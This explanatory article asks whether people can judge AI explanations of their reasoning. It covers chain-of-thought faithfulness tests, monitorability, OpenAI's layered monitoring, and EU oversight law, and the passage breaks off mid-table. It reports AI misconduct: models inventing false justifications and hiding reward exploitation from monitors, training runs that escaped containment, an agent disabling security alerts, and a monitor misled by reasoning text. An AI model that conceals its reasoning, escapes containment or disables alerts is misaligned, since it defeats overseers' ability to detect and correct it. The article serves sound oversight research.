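# Whether human overseers can judge AI explanations of their own reasoning

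## What it means to oversee an AI through its explanations

A human overseer accepts, rejects or escalates what an artificial intelligence (AI) system says or does. Many current systems, especially large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own), give reasons for their answers, and overseers read those reasons when they decide. Explanation-based oversight relies on these reasons as well as on the system's answers or actions. This assumes that people can tell a sound explanation from an unsound one, an assumption researchers can test.

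Suppose an AI system processes a claim for housing support and recommends that a caseworker in a benefits office refuse it. Its stated reason is that the bank statements show a regular monthly payment, apparently wages from a second job, which takes the household's income over the limit. The caseworker can accept the recommendation, reject it or pass the file to a senior colleague, and has forty more files to review.

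The system may have mistaken a sister's loan repayments for wages, or applied an income limit that is too low for a household of five. The caseworker can check both against the file and the rulebook. But every fact in the explanation could be true even if the system refused the claim for another reason, such as the claimant's address, and then wrote about income because refusals usually cite it. The explanation would then be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons did not produce the answer, and the caseworker couldn't detect this from the file and the rulebook.

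### Three kinds of explanation text

What the caseworker can learn depends partly on what kind of text is on the screen. The most direct kind is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. A language model builds its output piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text so far, so anything in the trace can affect the answer. As the software developer Armin Ronacher explains, the trace is ordinary text. The model learns in training to fill a scratchpad first, special markers separate the scratchpad from the answer, and a simple program sends the two to different places.

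A summary of the reasoning trace is a shorter text, usually written by another model. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summarized reasoning is that 1071 is 2 × 462 plus 147, 462 is 3 × 147 plus 21, and 147 is exactly 7 × 21, so the answer is 21. Anyone with a calculator can check each step. But the model that wrote the summary is not the one that solved the problem, and the solver never receives the summary. If a step is missing, a reader can't tell whether the solver skipped it or the summarizer left it out.

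A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after it has produced the answer. When the caseworker asks "why did you recommend refusal?", the model composes a new text, and it may do so without access to its earlier reasoning. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI's guide to its older o3 and o4-mini models, says that the system discards the reasoning text after each turn and keeps only the visible inputs and outputs. If a user asks one of those models to explain its last answer, it no longer has that reasoning text. Anthropic's system passes the full reasoning back in encrypted form, so a Claude model may still have it when the user asks. In both cases, the user does not see whether the new explanation matches the earlier reasoning.

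### What developers let people read

The companies that build the most capable models mostly show users a summary of a model's reasoning or none of it. OpenAI set the pattern in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison reported that ChatGPT showed some details of the reasoning but withheld the raw text. One of OpenAI's stated reasons was competitive advantage, which he took to mean keeping rivals from training their own models on the raw text. He objected that people who build on these models need to see how the models handled a prompt. In its guide to o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave safety as the reason for showing only summaries.

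Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw trace. Its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty reasoning field by default, and developers must request even a summary. Several of those models may also refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer. Google likewise offers developers summaries of its Gemini models' "raw thoughts" if they turn the option on. Models that people can download and run themselves are the exception. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells developers how to process the full trace from gpt-oss, its downloadable model, and adds that the models it hosts won't offer this for now.

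So unless the benefits office runs a downloadable model, the caseworker reads a summary, a post-hoc explanation or no reasoning at all. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an outside reader can't check this without the full reasoning to compare them with. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, so a customer can at least work out from the bill that it was longer than the summary.

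Staff inside the companies, by contrast, have monitoring tools that work on the model's reasoning itself. Experiments in which people judge raw traces therefore apply mainly to this small group of specialists. For the caseworker, experiments with summaries or after-the-fact justifications are more relevant.

### Who does the judging

Paid raters judge a model's answers during training, earlier than any other overseer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, a rater compares two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Raters typically get through many short items in a shift, and their expertise ranges from none in particular to a doctorate in the subject. They decide no actual cases, but their mistakes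 affect more people than any other overseer's. A caseworker who accepts a bad explanation harms one claimant, but if raters consistently prefer explanations that sound authoritative, training will push the model towards persuasiveness (the power to raise acceptance, whether or not the explanation is sound), which affects every later reader.

Safety staff at AI companies review transcripts that automated monitors have flagged. They have to decide whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) did something dangerous or unauthorized, and whether to stop it. They know more about how these models fail than any other group of readers, but they may lack time, because an agent can do damage while they read.

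The caseworker, like doctors, lawyers and programmers who use AI advice, decides individual cases and answers for the outcome. Most of these professionals know their own field far better than they know AI. This helps them spot a false statement about income limits, but does little to help them judge where the AI's recommendation came from. They are also often short of time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny by public officials into routine acceptance, and that officials may simply defer when an explanation takes too much effort to verify on the spot. It is an opinion article, though it draws partly on Spatola's own experiments. Spatola stresses the problem because American states, including Maryland and Texas, are now writing human review into their rules for government AI.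 Such rules can require a person to review a recommendation without giving them enough time to disagree with it.

Lay users ask a chatbot about something like a rash or a tenancy dispute and decide whether to believe the answer. They are not strictly overseers, because accepting or rejecting AI output is not their job. But they make much the same kind of judgment, and researchers often recruit members of the public for their experiments. Lay users can usually take as long as they like, though they often know too little about the subject to use the time well, and no colleague reviews their decision.

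### Where AI reviewers read first

Safety staff have a practical reason to want a model's reasoning read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought for misbehavior can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Other AI systems now do most of this reading, because no staff could get through everything that thousands of agents write.

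The fullest current example comes from OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a company post of October 29 on layered monitoring that lets human responders step in before an incident grows. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the steps:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes scan the model's internal activity for signs of trouble. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of what the probes let through, to catch what they missed. Its most sensitive workloads, such as frontier training runs, skip this step and go straight to the next.
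2. An AI reviewer goes through the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorized actions or attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened, and can write and run code to test the evidence.
4. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcripts with network logs and other outside records, and determines whether to alert a human.

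High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. People then examine the evidence and decide how to contain the problem, although some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically.

Human review of an alert can lead a developer to pause training. In September 2026, as Business Today reports, an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the open internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder was reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) while it strengthened its containment. OpenAI also replayed an earlier incident, in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face. In the replay, the alert came about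 half an hour after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

These figures come from the company itself and measure how fast a person responded, not how often that person reached the right verdict. AI investigators have presumably put together a case file by then, so the responder's job is partly to judge one AI's explanation of what another AI did. There may still be many files to review. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, a secondhand summary of an earlier OpenAI system, reports that roughly 1,000 conversations called for human review over one monitoring period.

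In some of these cases, the reviewer's judgment depends on the agent's stated reason. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. The action alone doesn't show whether the agent honestly misread the instruction or would have found some excuse anyway, so a reviewer has to decide how much weight to give its account. In the same post, OpenAI concedes that its monitors may miss misbehavior, in which case no human reads the account at all. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has also observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their reward while hiding this in their reasoning. The company now leaves the training reward unchanged when a monitor flags misconduct, so that training gives the model no incentive to hide it.

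Human oversight is much more limited outside OpenAI, which does not routinely pass flagged cases from external customers to its own reviewers. Where the system can intervene, it pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. The professional or the lay user may then have to decide what to do, with at most a summary of the reasoning.

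### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to decide who qualifies for public benefits, so the caseworker's system would be covered. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, to design each system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system. They must be able to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

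Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A benefits office would break this rule if it gave the job to an untrained temporary worker with no power to overrule the system. Neither article sets a standard of accuracy for overseers, so an office could train its staff and give them full authority without ever finding out whether they catch bad explanations.

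These duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to AI for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

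When the duties take effect, much will depend on what "competence" means for someone reading an AI's explanations. How accurately can people tell sound AI explanations from unsound ones? If some readers do better than others, is the difference explained by their epistemic level, meaning how far their ideas about knowledge and justification have developed?

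## When an explanation is sound

A sound explanation needs both argument quality, meaning its reasons are true and support the conclusion, and faithfulness, meaning those reasons produced the answer. Whether the answer is correct and whether the explanation is persuasive are separate questions.

### One question, four properties

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a small problem that can distinguish these properties. In an imaginary people called the Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four, and the options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. The right answer is 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. The table gives four invented ways a model might deal with the question.

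| How the model got its answer | What it wrote | Correct answer | Argument quality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 | "24% of 30% is 7.2%" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It copied 7.2% from an answer key left in the prompt | "24% of 30% is 7.2%" | Yes | Yes | No |
| It subtracted 24 from 30 and took the nearest option | "30 minus 24 is 6, and the nearest option is 7.2%" | Yes | No | Yes |
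| It overlooked that the 24% covers only owners | "24% own at least four, so the answer is 24%" | No | No | Yes |

Only the explanation in the top row is sound. In the row below it, the model gives a right answer but a false account of how it got there. If the answer key is wrong next time, the model may copy it again and write equally confident working for a wrong answer. The explanation in the bottom row accurately reports bad reasoning. It is unsound but still useful to an overseer, because it shows the mistake and anyone who rereads the question can catch it.

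True premises and valid steps guarantee a correct answer in arithmetic, but not in medicine. A doctor who diagnoses a common illness from typical symptoms has reasoned well even if the patient turns out to have a rare one, so an overseer can't grade an explanation just by checking whether the answer was right.

The table has no column for persuasiveness because it depends on the readers. To measure it, researchers could show the explanation to some people and only the answer to others, then compare how many in each group accept the answer. Three confident paragraphs in favor of 24% might well persuade more readers than the single line "0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072". *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites earlier research in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but the more convincing ones didn't better help them predict the model's answers to similar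 questions.

The top two rows of the table contain the same words, so closer reading won't distinguish them. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat faithfulness as a relation between the text and the model's internal computation, not as a property of the text alone. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by interfering with the model and seeing how its answers change.

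### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers plant a cause for the model's answer and check whether the model reports it. They ask a question, record the answer, and then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is 24%. If the model switches to 24%, the hint is the likely cause, and they check whether the reasoning trace mentions the professor. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

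Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, before companies sold models trained specifically to reason. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggestion supposedly from an expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the features.

Researchers at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame (2026). In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. This is worse than only omitting the hint, because a reader who checks the stated reasons is checking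 reasons the model made up.

The scores in 2026 are higher but uneven. Young gave 12 downloadable reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7%. Model size explained almost none of the difference. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints attributed to unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% for those attributed to the professor, and 35.5% for those attributed to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

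These figures do not establish steady progress since 2025. Young, like Anthropic, tested DeepSeek R1, but he got 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. He attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. That standard makes a large difference, since the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6% when he judged the same answers with a different automated method. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, though in every study some models regularly leave out a hint that changed their answer.

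Like most people, the caseworker in the benefits office reads the final answer and not the trace, and Young found that final answers mention the hint much less often. He searched both for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment in what they show users, but final answers may just leave out most of the working anyway.

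### Cutting, corrupting and forgetting

A model can also write a trace that doesn't affect its answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this at Anthropic in 2023 by cutting traces off after each sentence and asking for the answer immediately. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably didn't affect it. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, presumably because the model could already answer those without it.

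Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's trace. In the television problem, they changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. (They describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer.) A model that ignored its trace would have stayed with 7.2%, so the trace had some effect on its answer.

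Two further tests looked for reasoning that readers couldn't see. Replacing the whole trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace, which suggests the model wasn't just using the extra text as time to compute something it didn't write down. Rewording the trace also made little difference, so the model probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words.

These tests show whether a trace affects the answer, but that alone does not establish whether the trace is faithful. A math teacher who knows an answer at sight can still write out the correct working. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, raise this objection to one of Lanham and colleagues' best-known findings, that larger models often reason less faithfully. For that comparison, Lanham and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same answer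 with and without a trace. Bentham and colleagues applied this measure to three families of open models and corrected for the tendency of some weak models to favor a particular answer letter. The corrected scores closely tracked accuracy, which accounted for about three quarters of their variation (R² = 0.74). The measure may therefore largely reflect whether a model is good enough to answer without a trace.

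*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a newer method that tests single steps of a trace. Researchers take one sentence of the trace, train the model to forget what that sentence states, and then ask the question again without any trace. If the answer changes, the model was relying on something that the sentence expressed. Researchers can run this test only where the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, and the test doesn't show whether a person could have identified the important sentence by reading.

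### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to how researchers interpret hint tests. They argue that a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false, because a model's computation spreads over a vast number of internal operations and a few paragraphs of text can't list everything that influenced it. The hint may also have shaped the written steps even though none of them mentions it.

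They ran the usual hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the relevant traces did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on those supposedly unfaithful traces. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model was made to forget it. Replacing the trace with dots also changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

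Their most direct evidence comes from swapping traces. They took a trace that the model had written after seeing the professor's hint, but that never mentioned the professor, and placed it under the original question with the hint removed. The model then gave the professor's option a higher probability than it did with the trace it had written without the hint. The hint had therefore influenced the answer partly through the written steps.

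This answers the argument that a trace is worthless unless it names every influence, but it is less help to an overseer. Suppose the professor's hint favors 24%, and the model writes that 24% of Huhulians own at least four televisions. That sentence pushes the model towards 24%, so the trace would pass the swapping test. But a reader would take the error for carelessness and never learn that the model had deferred to a professor. In the benefits office, an explanation that focuses on income and leaves out the address would be "incomplete" in the same sense, and the address might have decided the claim.

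Zaman and Srivastava also asked the same hinted question many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one trace would mention the professor was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. With subtler hints, such as an answer hidden in formatting code, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. The sampling figures are less reliable than the rest because they depend on an AI judge that found only 31% of the mentions that people had identified. An overseer also normally reads one trace, not 16. Hint tests do overstate unfaithfulness if that means a trace is unconnected with the answer, but they are much better at estimating how often someone who reads a single trace will miss a decisive influence.

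Hint tests can also make a model look more faithful than it is. Li and colleagues found that 73% of traces in one set mentioned an authority's endorsement, but they couldn't establish that the endorsement affected the model the way the traces described. They tried seven times to locate its effect in a compact part of the model's internal activity and failed each time, possibly only because their methods were too weak. A trace could say the endorsement confirmed a calculation that the model never did.

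### Predicting the next answer

A more practical approach asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. They gave a second AI model one case with the first model's answer, and had it predict the answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is

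(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The main experiment used the kind of explanations that users see, and using reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

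That is encouraging for explanation-based oversight, with two reservations. The predictors were AI models, so the result doesn't show that a caseworker would benefit as much. Also, 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car drive on and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men.

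### Noticing a problem is a different test

Safety staff can often manage with explanations that are not fully faithful, as long as they are monitorable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as "how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior" from the model's reasoning and actions. An explanation is monitorable if it lets a reader notice when something is wrong. For example, a model might write that it has seen the answer key but will solve the problem itself, and then copy the key anyway. Its explanation is false, but any attentive reader now knows that the model saw the key.

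A reader can also miss an error in a faithful trace if the trace is too long or technical. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore look at both legibility, meaning that a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning that the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output.

Researchers also score monitorability by how well a monitor performs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the share of problem cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it lets through. A monitor that catches 80% of problem cases and lets through 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability separately. It uses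 Mayne and colleagues' prediction test for faithfulness, and for monitorability it tests whether a monitor can detect a planted influence.

In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, an AI monitor correctly sorted all 22 cases by whether an authority's hint had changed the answer. But every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged one was right, so a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well. Despite its perfect score, the monitor may have gained nothing from the trace.

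More text can also make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how many records the model reviewed or why its performance fell. Perhaps the reasoning contained plausible excuses, and its persuasiveness made the violations harder to detect. The reviewer was an AI, and other experiments have found that reading the reasoning helps, so this result doesn't establish a general rule.

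OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the task will get harder as models improve. More capable models can solve more of a problem without writing anything down, and some kinds of training make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI describes measures of these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the findings support Korbak and colleagues' warning that this form of oversight may not last.

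### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists ran a version of the hint test on people long before it was tried on language models. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

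Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, and instead infer a plausible reason from common ideas about why people choose things. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only heard about the situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can still be right about their reasons, particularly when the real cause is also the obvious one.

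Faithfulness is therefore a demanding standard, which a human colleague would often fail to meet. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. Nisbett and Wilson's participants showed no such advantage over outsiders. The models' advantage suggests that their explanations contain more than a good guess, but the tasks in the two studies differ too much to conclude that models know themselves better than people do.

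A post-hoc explanation is the closest parallel to the shoppers' reasons, but a reasoning trace can help produce the answer, as the swapping experiment showed.

### What a reader can learn from the text alone

All this suggests an argument that overseers with only an explanation in front of them can check just half of what makes it sound:

1. Whether the stated reasons are true and support the conclusion depends on the text and on facts and rules that a reader can look up.
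2. Whether those reasons produced the answer depends on what happened inside the model.
3. Different internal processes can lead to the same text.
4. A reader who has only the text has no other evidence of what happened inside.

It follows that such a reader can check argument quality but not faithfulness.

The claim about argument quality holds in principle, but the reader has to be able to check the argument. In a computer security example from Li and colleagues, a model claimed that a program would reserve too little memory for text containing a certain special character. A jury of three AI models, which had the code and a reference answer, unanimously accepted this. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it stop at the same character, so the copy always fits. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses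 as incorrect. The human reviewers agreed only moderately about one model's analyses (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so even experts with all the materials can differ about argument quality.

Faithfulness depends, by definition, on what happened inside the model. But people without access to the model's internals can still investigate it, since most of the tests above rely on behavior.

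The table shows that different processes can lead to the same text, and the hint experiments show that real models do leave out what influenced their answers. But some texts fit certain processes much better than others. When Lanham and colleagues' model calculated 6% and then chose 4.67%, its working did not lead to its answer, so something it hadn't written down must have influenced the choice. A reader can spot such an inconsistency from the text alone and count it as evidence against faithfulness. Consistency is only weak evidence for faithfulness, because a model can leave out a decisive hint and still write steps that fit together.

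The argument's weakest assumption is that overseers have no other evidence, because in practice they often have more than one text to compare. Safety staff can check an agent's stated plan against the log of what it did. GPT-5.2's appeal to non-intervention looks fine until an overseer sees its choice in the mirror-image case. Asking again helps less reliably. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, it got models to mention the professor but mostly not the hints hidden in formatting, so an influence may be present even if a model never mentions it. If the caseworker asks the model directly whether the claimant's address mattered, the reply is another post-hoc explanation that needs checking.

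We should therefore conclude only that a reader who has just the text can sometimes show that an explanation is unfaithful, but can't show that it is faithful. A careful reader may catch more false premises and contradictions than a careless one, but no reader can use the text alone to distinguish the cases in the top two rows of the table.

The caseworker would learn more by submitting the same claim with a different address. If the recommendation changed but the explanation still cited income, the caseworker would have strong reason to doubt the original explanation. If the recommendation stayed the same, the address would be less likely to be the cause, but any factor the caseworker hadn't thought to change could still be. If the system doesn't allow such reruns, the caseworker can only check the income figures and take the rest on trust.

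## How to measure whether a reader can tell sound from unsound

To test whether a reader can judge an AI's recommendations, a researcher needs cases where the right answer is already known. The usual experiment shows a reader a series of AI answers, some right and some wrong, and records which ones the reader accepts. Researchers can score those acceptances in several ways, and different scores can rank the same readers in opposite orders. Almost all of these scores depend on whether the AI's answer was correct rather than whether its explanation was sound, so they measure the ability to judge explanations only indirectly.

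### Hits, false alarms and two numbers

If the AI's answer is correct, accepting it is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. If the answer is wrong, accepting it is a false alarm and rejecting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers the reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers the reader accepts.

These terms come from signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s. As Wixted explains in *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), the theory treats a judgment as a noisy measurement. Each answer gives the reader some impression of how right it looks. Correct answers look better on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reader has to pick a cut-off and accept whatever looks better than that. Two numbers describe the result:

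d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average correct answer and the average wrong one as the reader perceives them. It is zero if the reader can't tell them apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off. It is zero if the reader leans neither way and negative if the reader leans towards accepting.

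Wixted's example is a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One person says yes to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and gets 84% of the test right. Another says yes to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, and gets 74% right. Both tell old faces from new ones about equally well (d′ is about 2 for each). The second person scores lower because they say yes more readily (c is about −1, against 0 for the first).

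The formulas break down when a reader accepts every correct answer or rejects every wrong one, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually adjust the rate, so that 25 acceptances out of 25 count as 24.5. The formulas also assume that impressions of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out, which is often untrue of real data. If readers also rate their confidence, a researcher can avoid that assumption by calculating H and F at every cut-off and measuring the area under the resulting curve. Another option is to show two answers side by side and ask which is correct, which removes the cut-off, but an overseer normally sees one recommendation at a time.

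### Accuracy can reward accepting everything

Suppose the benefits system produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A caseworker who accepts all of them without reading is correct 95% of the time. A more careful colleague accepts 90% of the right recommendations (855) and rejects 60% of the wrong ones (30), but scores lower on accuracy, at 88.5%.

The careful colleague has a d′ of about 1.5, while the other caseworker cannot tell sound recommendations from unsound ones at all. The colleague stops 30 bad decisions but also sends back 95 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general rule that the best cut-off depends on how common each kind of case is, the reader's d′, and how good or bad each outcome is. Here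 the colleague does more good than harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. That seems an easy condition to meet if a rejection only means that a senior officer looks at the file, while a wrong acceptance leaves a family without rent money.

The colleague could also score above 95% by becoming less careful. With the same d′, the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy accepts 99.6% of the right recommendations and 87.5% of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 95.3%. An office that ranked its staff by accuracy would therefore push its best reader to let most errors through.

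Unequal numbers of right and wrong answers can distort d′ as well. If a researcher applies the usual correction to the caseworker who accepts everything, H becomes 0.9995 and F becomes 0.99, which gives a d′ of about 0.95 even though the caseworker never opened a file. Experiments therefore often use as many wrong answers as right ones. This makes the scores easier to interpret but the test less like the job, because few offices would buy a system that was wrong half the time.

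### Oversight as error detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to the kind of oversight that laws now require. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They treat the error as the signal, so a "yes" means the person reports an error. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so it helps to check which convention each study uses before comparing their figures.

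Langer and colleagues discuss features of the task, the system and the person that might affect either number. Epistemic level would be a feature of the person. It might make readers better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or only more suspicious of everything, and accuracy alone wouldn't show which. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI assistance generally for measuring performance and agreement with the AI but missing changes in how much evidence people want before they decide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a later framework, adds that overseers must first find the relevant cues, and that inattention, low motivation or poor training can stop them, as when a caseworker never looks at the bank statements.

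*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the cut-off for rejecting an answer can move on its own, although its overseers were five language models, not people. The models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how thorough a check was claimed in the accompanying account. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations in every case, but more detailed accounts made some models reject more of the good ones. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. Its accuracy fell because it had become more suspicious, though it was no worse at spotting errors. The models were always shown the evidence of each error, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an error is hard to find.

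### Five kinds of explanation in one experiment

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar comparison with people, using the kinds of explanation that AI users see. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They expected these readers to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were drawn at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

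The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, which another model wrote in under 250 words
- the answer with a post-hoc explanation that argued it was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not

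Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade readers without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation "genuinely improves" readers' ability to tell right from wrong. They don't report d′ or c, so the table below calculates both from their published percentages. The counts are the whole numbers that fit those percentages, and the intervals are approximate 95% ranges.

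| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 56 of 92 (60.9%) | 49 of 92 (53.3%) | 53.8% | 0.19 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 73 of 96 (76.0%) | 53 of 96 (55.2%) | 60.4% | 0.58 (0.20 to 0.95) | −0.42 |
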